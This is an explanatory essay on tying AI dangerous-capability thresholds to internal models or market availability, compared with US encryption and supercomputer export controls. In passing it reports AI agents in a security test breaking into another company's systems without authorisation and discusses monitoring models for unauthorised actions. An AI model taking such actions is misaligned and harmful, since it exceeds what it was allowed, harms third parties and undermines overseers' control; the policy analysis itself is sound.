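# Should dangerous-capability thresholds follow the most advanced models inside AI labs or the models already on the market?

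## What a threshold can be tied to

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or company policy requires extra testing, security or restrictions for an AI model. People worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. AI companies began publishing safety policies based on such thresholds in 2023, and California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for developers to set their own. These texts differ on whether the thresholds cover a company's strongest model or only the models available to outsiders.

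In August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced the question of whether a dangerous-capability threshold applied to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

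Under OpenAI's policy, the Critical threshold applied to Astra for 27 days while the model had no customers. The company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. No government had ordered these steps. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

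A slightly weaker model would have faced different requirements under the same policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm before deployment for a model at the lower "High" level, but during development for a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a High model, so OpenAI had to have some security in place while building it, but the heavier requirements did not apply until release.

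Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the main options for a threshold, which are training compute, risk and capability. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easy to count, but it becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as algorithms improve. A risk threshold would limit the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for crashes per flight hour, but nobody can yet estimate those numbers well for AI. Capability thresholds are a common compromise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve company policies.

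A model's abilities stay the same on the day of release, but its risk can change because risk also depends on who can use the model, what they could have used instead, and what the model can access. A rule based only on ability ignores these factors, and accounting for them requires considering availability in some way.

### The ladder of availability

A model is least available during training, when the developer runs it only in its own training and test environments. The next stage is internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines this as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. In practice, the company's own staff and software use the model for research and coding.

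The next level up is restricted release, in which a developer gives access to a chosen group of outsiders. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a closed network of partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026). General release lets any customer use a model through an app or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make the model work. The top level is open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

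A model can be at two stages of release at once. When OpenAI announced Astra's general release, it kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A rule that takes effect "at release" therefore has to specify what must be released, and to whom, before it applies.

How much a model's stage of release matters depends on the danger. OpenAI described two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. In the first, a malicious person uses the model to attack somebody. This requires access, so the danger grows as the model is released to more people. In the second, the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised, which it can do even in a test environment. This had already happened that summer, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of another company,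 Hugging Face. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before its release.

Thresholds that apply before release matter more than they did, because companies may keep their best models internal, where duties that begin at release would never apply. Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that companies would use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working lives, and called the lack of attention to this a blind spot. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. They also said that by November 2026 people inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models at all. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the issue on the record: "Keeping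 a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Trigger, exemption and baseline

Availability can enter a rule in three places, and people who argue about "marginal risk" or "waiting until release" often mix them up.

A threshold can be tied to a trigger, the event that makes an obligation begin. The obvious trigger is release, but it can also be a test result or the first internal use, and one threshold can have several triggers. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, a High score in cybersecurity triggers security controls immediately, but protections against misuse are required only for external deployment. Large-scale internal use probably triggers protections against the model's own misbehaviour.

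Market availability can serve as an exemption. A control introduced for some other reason then ends once the same or similar technology is available elsewhere. The developer of the first model to cross the threshold is subject to the control until enough others catch up, after which it no longer applies to anyone.

A threshold can also be tied to a baseline, the set of tools evaluators compare a model with when they judge how much danger it adds. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quotes it, is based on how much the model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. A moving baseline consists of whatever models and tools are available now, and the risk a model adds beyond theirs is its marginal risk. Meta's policy leans toward a moving baseline, since its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, if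 two companies' models both enable the same catastrophe, neither meets that test.

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model that solves 70 of 100 hard hacking tasks, the danger threshold is 60, and the tools of 2021 solve 5. Whether the lab has duties today depends on the rule. A release trigger imposes duties only from the day of release. An exemption imposes them as soon as the model passes 60, but lifts them if a model already on the market also passes 60. Under either kind of baseline, duties apply if the lab's model solves at least 30 more tasks than the tools it is compared with.

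| Rule | Best model on the market solves 20 | It solves 45 | It solves 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release trigger | No | No | No |
| Availability exemption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed baseline (2021 tools) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving baseline | Yes | No | No |

The lab's model is the same in every cell. If the lab releases it, every cell in the top row becomes "Yes" and the other rows do not change.

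When the rival is strong, neither the release trigger nor the exemption rule binds the lab before release, and only the release trigger binds it afterwards. When the rival is weak, only the exemption rule binds the lab before release.

The middle column shows a problem that only moving baselines have. Going from 20 tasks to 45 and then from 45 to 70 adds 25 each time. Neither step reaches 30, so two developers can take the public from 20 tasks to 70 without either incurring any obligation. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated. After ten years, almost any useful model will look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, even if people can download an equally capable one for free.

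The case for considering which models are already on the market is strongest for misuse. A criminal whom one company turns away can go to another, so restricting only the first company protects few people. The case is much weaker for a model's unauthorised actions, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment causes damage whether or not a competitor sells a similar agent.

Measures of availability also miss capabilities that several labs have but haven't released. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). A baseline drawn from models on the market would have missed this ability, even though two labs had it.

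### Three ideas from export control

Governments have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. US export rules require licences to send certain technology abroad, and they account for that technology's availability in three ways.

*§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines technology or software as "published" when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. This includes release through open libraries, conferences and websites. Published material generally falls outside export controls. The exceptions include some encryption software and files ready to run on a machine that makes gun parts, so a government can keep controlling something that is already on the internet.

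The usual reasons for the exemption are free speech and research. Requiring a licence to publish would mean requiring government permission to speak, and scientists need to share their results. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a researcher who wants to send a paper to a foreign journal, in a field where exports to every country but Canada need a licence. The researcher doesn't need one, because publication will make the results public anyway. Oddly, this means the owner of a technology can end the control on it by giving it to everyone.

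"Mass-market" software is software on ordinary sale to the public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) describes it as sold from stock at retail, without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail, electronically or by telephone. This test is part of a clause called the *General Software Note*, another version of which adds that users must be able to install the product without much help from the supplier. People justify lighter controls on such software by arguing that strict ones would be unenforceable, since officials cannot track every copy that is bought in a shop and carried across a border.

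That reason applies well to open-weight models but poorly to general release, because a company that keeps the weights still handles every request and can refuse a customer. OpenAI, for instance, makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

"Foreign availability" is an official finding about what other suppliers offer, and the eCFR's *§ 768.1 Introduction* sets four conditions for it. Buyers must actually be able to get the item, from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality, and in a quantity sufficient to make the US control ineffective. For a country under controls, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs, so that US exports would add nothing significant. Comparable quality covers performance, maintenance and service life. This standard is much more demanding than pointing to a rival's product as proof that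 the technology is available.

The argument is about money as much as security, because if the buyer can get the same thing from a foreign firm, the control loses American firms sales without keeping the item from the buyer. Even after a finding that the item is available abroad, the President can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then pursue negotiations with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. The mandatory review excludes encryption items that moved from the munitions list in 1996.

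### Too late and too long

A rule tied to availability can fail in two directions, and the cases in the following sections supply evidence of both.

Control comes too late when a technology can already do serious harm before the duties begin. The delay runs from the day the ability existed in a form that could hurt outsiders to the day the rule first bound anyone. Ending a control before substitutes are really available counts as the same mistake, because people again face the danger without the protection. The mistake can't be undone when a model's weights are open.

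A control has lasted too long if it remains after buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere, in quality and quantity. Sellers lose business, researchers lose time, and defenders may go without tools that attackers have. Even a well-aimed rule imposes significant burdens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and the company warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate defensive work.

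It is easier to tell when a control should have started than when it should have ended, at least if the developer publishes its test results. The end date depends on when a substitute is good enough. Someone has to judge that, and a seller who wants the control lifted has a strong incentive to name an earlier date than the officials who run it.

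## Encryption exemptions for published and mass-market products

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government classed it as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. By the early 1990s software companies wanted encryption in ordinary products such as web browsers, and over the next decade officials kept raising the maximum strength they allowed companies to export. For much of that time people abroad could already download strong encryption for free, so officials repeatedly had to decide whether this was a reason to lift the controls.

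The controls applied only to exports. American companies could make, use and sell encryption of any strength at home, so developing a more advanced product in the laboratory did not trigger the controls. The dispute was over exemptions for products sent abroad.

### The 40-bit limit

The rules measured encryption strength by key length. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and someone who doesn't have it can try every possible string until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

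The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 agreement between the government and a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, sets out the terms. Mass-market software could move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's lighter controls if it used one of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key and users could not alter the encryption. Public keys, which two computers use to set up a connection, have to be longer and had a separate limit of 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key, and the product passed if it produced the correct scrambled text.

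The study committee looked for an analytical basis for the number 40 but couldn't find one, and thought a political compromise was the most likely explanation. Many people outside government assumed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would allow the export only of encryption it could break.

Amateurs could soon break 40-bit encryption too. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, cracked a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. At about 830,000 keys a second, that machine would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

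### From 40 bits to any length

Much stronger encryption had already left the country. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Later versions used 128-bit keys. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years over the export and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

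That November, the president moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. A White House (1996) memorandum cited the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy and the importance of the market to the US economy. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's export office, issued the new rules in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). For two years, companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they committed to developing or selling products with "key recovery", which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew this permission every six months by showing progress on an approved business plan.

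The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected at once. Its *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) argued that the policy left international communications vulnerable because the dominant hardware and software makers were American and had to follow the export rules. The paper also called key recovery a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards.

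In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery commitment and allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country after a one-time review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A decade later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), the same Commerce office under a new name, deleted the key-recovery exception as obsolete.

In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinate export controls, adopted the Cryptography Note. Until then the group's General Software Note had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length, though the United States hadn't allowed its own companies to do so. The new note removed encryption from that general exemption, exempted mass-market products only with keys of up to 64 bits, and extended this exemption to hardware. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign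 Policy Report* (2001) called the change "essential to close loopholes". The note therefore loosened the rules for American sellers and tightened them for sellers in countries that had used the full exemption.

The 64-bit ceiling mattered only briefly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies export keys of any length to non-government customers after a review. Widely available "retail" products could also go to foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002), published on 6 June, removed the ceiling from the mass-market category after the Wassenaar countries agreed to do so.

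| Date | What companies could export without an individual licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Approved algorithm and a State Department test |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products | Review and a key-recovery plan |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products | Review |
| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government buyers | Review, with sales reports for many products |
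| June 2002 | Mass-market products of any key length | Review, with no sales reports |
| June 2010 | Most mass-market products | Company registration and a yearly report |

The 2002 change had a limited effect because companies had already been exporting products with long keys for more than two years. It mostly freed sellers from reporting their exports and from the remaining controls on foreign goods containing a small share of American encryption.

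### The mass-market test and the review

Being on sale everywhere was never enough by itself. Under the 2002 rule, a company with a new program had to go through roughly these steps:

1. Check that the program meets the usual mass-market conditions of unrestricted retail sale and easy installation.
2. Check that buyers cannot easily change how it encrypts. This excludes products into which a customer could plug stronger encryption.
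3. If the key is 64 bits or shorter, notify the Bureau of Industry and Security and export immediately.
4. If the key is longer, send the bureau a review request with technical specifications and answers to a set list of questions. A copy goes to a second office, at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.
5. Ship immediately to buyers in the European Union and eight other countries, and to most other places after 30 days. Sales to seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism stay restricted.

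The government kept the review after it had dropped every limit on key length. According to the National Research Council, one of the control's two purposes was to let the government monitor and influence commercial encryption, since a company that wanted to export had to explain its product to officials. The government could stop blocking sales and still keep much of that benefit. By then it was blocking few sales. In the 2000 fiscal year, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, officials handled 1,094 licence applications for encryption, approved 842, returned 243 without action and denied nine.

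The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the 30-day review wait for most mass-market products with a company registration and an annual report in which sellers classified their own products. Officials kept the wait for a few sensitive categories, and they required a licence for selling governments outside a list of close allies any encryption products that could attack or disrupt networks. By 2010 the strictest rules depended on what a product could do to other people's systems, and key length mattered much less.

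### Published code and *Bernstein*

In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) excluded encryption software from the exemption for published software. Otherwise, anyone could have ended the control on a program by posting it online. Clinton argued that encryption software must be controlled because of its "functional capacity", meaning what it does on a computer, regardless of any information it might also convey.

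Under the 1996 rule, a printed book containing a program's source code, the text that programmers write, could be exported without a licence, but the same text on a disk needed one. The Bureau of Export Administration recognised this loophole and reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP used the loophole to ship its source code to Europe as books, then scanned the pages back into a computer.

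Posting code on a website counted as an export unless the owner took precautions. The Federal Register (1996) describes an acceptable system, which checked that each computer requesting the file was in the United States, warned users about the export rules and made them confirm that they understood them.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, sued the government on free-speech grounds. The government answered that it was regulating a tool. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the majority held that source code is expressive when cryptographers use it to share ideas, so requiring a licence amounted to requiring permission to speak. The licensing system also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no court review. The dissenting judge thought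 source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use it to protect their messages and very few to express anything.

*Bernstein v. United States* did not settle whether code is speech, though people often cite it as the case that did. The appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new export rules came out before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the original judges to reconsider. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that the new rules allowed him to post his code. That April, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could still justify the controls.

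Philip Karn, who wanted to export a disk of encryption code, argued in court that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. The judge treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to rule on it.

The Commerce Department eventually solved most of the problem by replacing the licence requirement with a notice requirement. From January 2000, anyone could post source code publicly without a review, as long as they emailed the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it.

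### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls relied heavily on a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company. By March 1996 the company had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and it judged the foreign ones comparable in quality to American ones. The National Research Council was more skeptical of the evidence because the company had brochures for the products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves.

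The brochures alone revealed serious weaknesses. One Danish product used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), but its users typed the key as eight characters. If they used only lower-case letters, there were 26^8 possible keys, about 209 billion, less than a fifth as many as in a 40-bit system. A British product accepted single-character keys. The committee added that American products were not necessarily better, and that most buyers had no reliable way to tell.

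A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. The study and the survey could both be right, because the survey mostly found separate security tools, while the officials were looking for word processors and other everyday programs with encryption built in. Far more people would use those everyday programs, so the survey's list of products showed that a determined buyer could get encryption but was poor evidence of what most people would use.

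Clinton's order exempted encryption from the foreign-availability procedure, under which a formal finding might have settled the matter. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about those products could not be made public or examined in court without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to, and no outsider could force a finding.

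Code-breaking demonstrations were harder to dispute than surveys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cracked a DES message in 56 hours with a custom machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested around 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Although this proved nothing about foreign competitors, it showed that a moderately rich criminal could now break the encryption that American companies were still struggling to export.

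### Did the limits trail the market?

The exemptions lagged far behind the technology. The 56-bit DES became a US federal standard in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it, according to the National Research Council. Companies could not export it freely until the end of 1998, 21 years after it became a standard and about five months after the cracking machine had shown it to be weak. In 1996, the Council had recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology changed, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. If the government had followed that advice, companies could have exported 56-bit products for two years before the machine showed that DES was weak.

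It is less clear whether the limits lagged behind foreign competitors' products. The security agencies argued that American products dominated the world market, so weakening them weakened encryption everywhere. They pointed out that much of the traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption a fair amount. Few foreign companies sold convenient products with encryption built in, and over half of world information technology sales came from the United States.

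This argument is stronger than critics allowed. A spy agency can learn a lot from people who never think about security and use whatever software comes with their computer. PGP was free, but these people did not install it. Adding strong encryption to a popular American program would have made a big difference for them, even with hundreds of alternatives on sale. An exemption that lifts a control as soon as a substitute exists does not account for whether people use the substitute.

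The argument has limits. Major powers made their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and American export rules could not restrict it. Hostile governments were also the least likely to worry about pirating American software. Encryption was uncommon inside the United States too, where it was legal to sell at any strength. The committee concluded that the controls and a general lack of interest in security had probably both kept use low. Their effects are hard to separate because the export rules also weakened products sold at home.

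Estimates of the commercial cost varied widely. One survey put American companies' losses in 1993 at $160 million, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Lost sales are hard to count because some foreign customers may never have asked an American company for a bid. Still, the committee thought that even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, was significant.

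The harm to security is better documented. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version with keys of up to 128 bits and offered a weaker 40-bit version for download. Most Americans had the 40-bit version because downloading was more convenient. In another case, intruders copied files from a multinational company's support office in China. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install encryption there because the office had a Chinese owner.

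Some of this weakness outlived the controls by 15 years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method, and in 2015 many servers still accepted the old "export-grade" methods. Researchers announced an attack called FREAK that March, and the NSA's public website was among those at risk. An attacker between the browser and the server changed the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit public key, the maximum under the 1992 agreement. Flawed browsers accepted this key even though they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could then break it with about $100 of rented computing power and read or alter the traffic.

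Logjam followed in May 2015. It used the same trick against a different method of agreeing on keys, but the flaw was in the connection protocol itself, so a browser could follow the protocol correctly and still be vulnerable. The researchers estimated that it affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Nobody has published a count of people harmed by either attack. Companies had built the weak methods into their software to satisfy the export rules, and lifting the limits did not remove them from software already in use. The rules did not require anyone to keep those methods after 2000, however, and browser bugs and careless maintenance also contributed.

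The largest gap in the evidence is how much intelligence agencies lost when the limits ended. The most thorough public study dates from 1996, before the main relaxations. The Bureau of Export Administration said in 2001 that the remaining controls were achieving their purpose, but it gave no figures on intercepted communications. It would be useful to compare the share of intercepted traffic that agencies could read before and after January 2000, but no such comparison is public. Even a comparison like this would be hard to interpret, because online shopping was growing quickly at the time and would have increased the use of encryption under almost any rule.

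## Computer and chip limits raised as the market caught up

The US limited computer exports by speed, much as it limited encryption exports by key length. Officials worried that countries such as China and Russia would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. Between 1992 and 2002 they raised the limit almost a thousandfold, usually because they believed faster machines were already on sale around the world or soon would be. Congress had its auditors check that belief several times, so we have unusually good evidence on how well the government judged what was available.

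### A limit measured in MTOPS

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer's maker calculated its score by counting the arithmetic operations each processor could complete in a second under ideal conditions and combining the results. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, with a 32-bit operation worth two-thirds of a 64-bit one. A company needed a licence to export a computer above the limit and often had to agree to safeguards, such as restricting who could use the machine.

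Before 1991, the United States and Japan, the only major producers of the fastest computers, controlled them by name, using a joint list of about ten models. The two countries replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1991, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Makers of desktop workstations soon found that the government was treating their products as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited one of these companies, Silicon Graphics, in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit.

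From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The limits below are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date announced or published | Limit (MTOPS) | New personal computer, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Under 80 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 100 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 150 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 1,200 |
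| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 1,600 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 2,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4,500 |

Most of the limits come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress. The estimates for personal computers are typical clock speeds multiplied by the operations per clock tick counted for each chip under the formula, about 1.2 for early Pentiums and 2.3 for the Pentium III and 4. They fit the 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS that the report gives for new desktops in 2004.

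Ordinary personal computers never stayed close to the limit for long. In 1992 the limit was at least two and a half times a PC's speed, and ten years later it was about 40 times. The pressure to raise it came from workstations and servers with many processors, which far fewer people bought. When officials said the market had caught up, they meant the fastest machines that companies sold in some quantity.

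### Between what cannot be controlled and what is dangerous

Goodman and colleagues tried to replace bargaining over the limit with a method. They started from three conditions that must hold for any limit to make sense: some important military work requires fast computers, some hostile country is capable of doing that work, and governments can control the machines.

The method gives a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries can get regardless of the rules, either because they build it themselves or because sellers ship too many to track. Whether officials can track a computer depends on its size, price and sales channels, how many exist and how easily a buyer can upgrade it. The study assumed that a computer model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale.

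The upper bound is the lowest speed, above the lower bound, at which a computer becomes good enough for some dangerous use. A higher limit would leave some computers good enough for that use uncontrolled. To find the upper bound, the study asked people who did such work for the US military how slow a machine they could manage with. Often they could manage with a much slower machine than the one they had. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

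In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including sonar sensor development and some radar processing, began at about 7,000. Another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have restricted the computers needed for both groups without covering machines that could no longer be controlled.

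But the two bounds were moving towards each other. The computers that could not be controlled got faster every year, while better software reduced the speed needed for a given task. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Once the lower bound passed 7,000, a limit of 7,000 would burden sellers without preventing anyone from pursuing the first group of uses. Officials could then raise the limit to protect the second group, until the lower bound passed the new limit too. After that, no limit would be useful unless a more demanding use had appeared.

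The danger remains when this happens. The study concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed for basic codebreaking or for designing a nuclear weapon that would explode. It argued for removing a use from the list because the control had stopped working. A government that still feared the use would have to restrict something else, such as manufacturing equipment.

Goodman and colleagues thought installed machines were better evidence of what was available than vendors' offerings, since a vendor may offer a machine four times as fast as the largest one any customer has installed. They also argued that an imperfect control can be worthwhile, because it succeeds if it makes an adversary spend more money and time. They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

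The lower bound is the hardest number to defend. The researchers had about three months, and they described controllability as partly a matter of judgement. *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised them for offering no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Their estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and they had not estimated what tracking would cost.

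### Nobody had assessed the military uses

The government relied heavily on the Stanford study when it raised the limits in January 1996. The study was supposed to assess what hostile countries could do with faster computers, but its principal author told GAO that the data did not exist. The study therefore covered American uses and recommended gathering the missing data. Officials raised the limits without gathering it. The Defense Department did no threat assessment because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it for one.

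The Energy Department finished such an assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It found that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because both had just gathered data from nuclear tests. A country building its first simple bomb would need only personal computers. The harm a computer of a given speed could do therefore depended on what else the buyer had, and a single threshold for dozens of countries could not account for those differences.

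GAO also disputed that the machines were available abroad. American companies' subsidiaries dominated foreign sales. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide reported no sales to third-tier countries, and one German company reported several sales. Japan and Germany also had their own export controls. GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

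The Commerce Department answered that "foreign availability" was an outdated Cold War concept, and that the test should be whether a computer was available anywhere in the world, including from American companies and their resellers. This is a serious objection, since an American server bought through a dealer in a third country is as useful to a Chinese buyer as a foreign one. But this test makes the argument for lifting a control partly circular, because the more American companies sell under a loose limit, the harder their machines are to track, and the stronger the case becomes for loosening the limit again.

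Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998 by requiring a report each time the president raised the limit. The report had to cover the foreign supply of computers between the old and new limits, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The act also required GAO to review the changes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the increase to 85,000 MTOPS did not meet this standard, and GAO examined the next increase in more detail.

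The 2002 increase depended on a forecast in the president's report to Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, scoring about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. The report listed ten companies that it said would make them, and GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002). As of May 2002, only Unisys, an American company, was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one because they saw too little software and demand.

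The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 limit on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses. By the Defense Department's figures, computers at or below that speed could meet 98% of its computing needs.

The State Department defended the increase by arguing that countries could link smaller computers into clusters. By 2004, 16 to 32 new desktops would together have scored 190,000 MTOPS, so by that measure the government raised the limit perhaps two years early. But the score exaggerates what a cluster can do. Linked desktops work well on jobs that divide into independent pieces but badly on those where the processors must constantly exchange results. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that clusters were not equivalent to a single fast machine.

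It is hard to say how much damage the early increases did. The old limits had blocked few sales. In the 1995 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers and denied one. The government mainly gave up the chance to ask questions before a computer left the country. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sent 77 such computers to China without individual licences. Others illegally sent 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which an IBM subsidiary later paid an $8.5 million fine. Checking afterwards was a poor substitute because inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of more than 700 checks in China.

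GAO later found that the government had raised the limits several times without adequate justification. This finding concerned the government's reasoning, and GAO did not identify a weapon that the newly unrestricted computers had made possible. Nobody was in a good position to find one, because the government had not decided in advance which uses to look for.

### The formal test for foreign availability

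The government already had a procedure for checking claims like the Itanium forecast. A company can submit evidence that foreign suppliers sell a controlled product, or an advisory committee can certify that they do. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts the claim, it opens an assessment, according to the eCFR's *Procedures*. BIS then gathers its own evidence and consults the Defense and State Departments and industry, according to its *Foreign availability assessment*. It tests the evidence against the four conditions on actual supply, foreign source, quantity and quality, then recommends a decision to the Commerce Secretary, who makes the final determination.

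No one seems to have published a count of how often companies or officials have used the procedure. It led to looser controls on computers at least once, in 1989, when the Commerce Department decontrolled personal computers similar to IBM's PC AT after finding equivalents abroad. Officials did not use it to raise the limits in 2002 or 2006. In 2002 they told GAO that industry had already made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for formal assessments.

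The law did not require a formal assessment before the president raised a limit, and the informal route was faster and easier for everyone who wanted the increase. The 190,000 MTOPS limit would probably have failed the formal test, because the only company producing the server was American, and Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers above even the old limit of 85,000 to China, Russia or India in 2001.

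### Replacing the score in 2006

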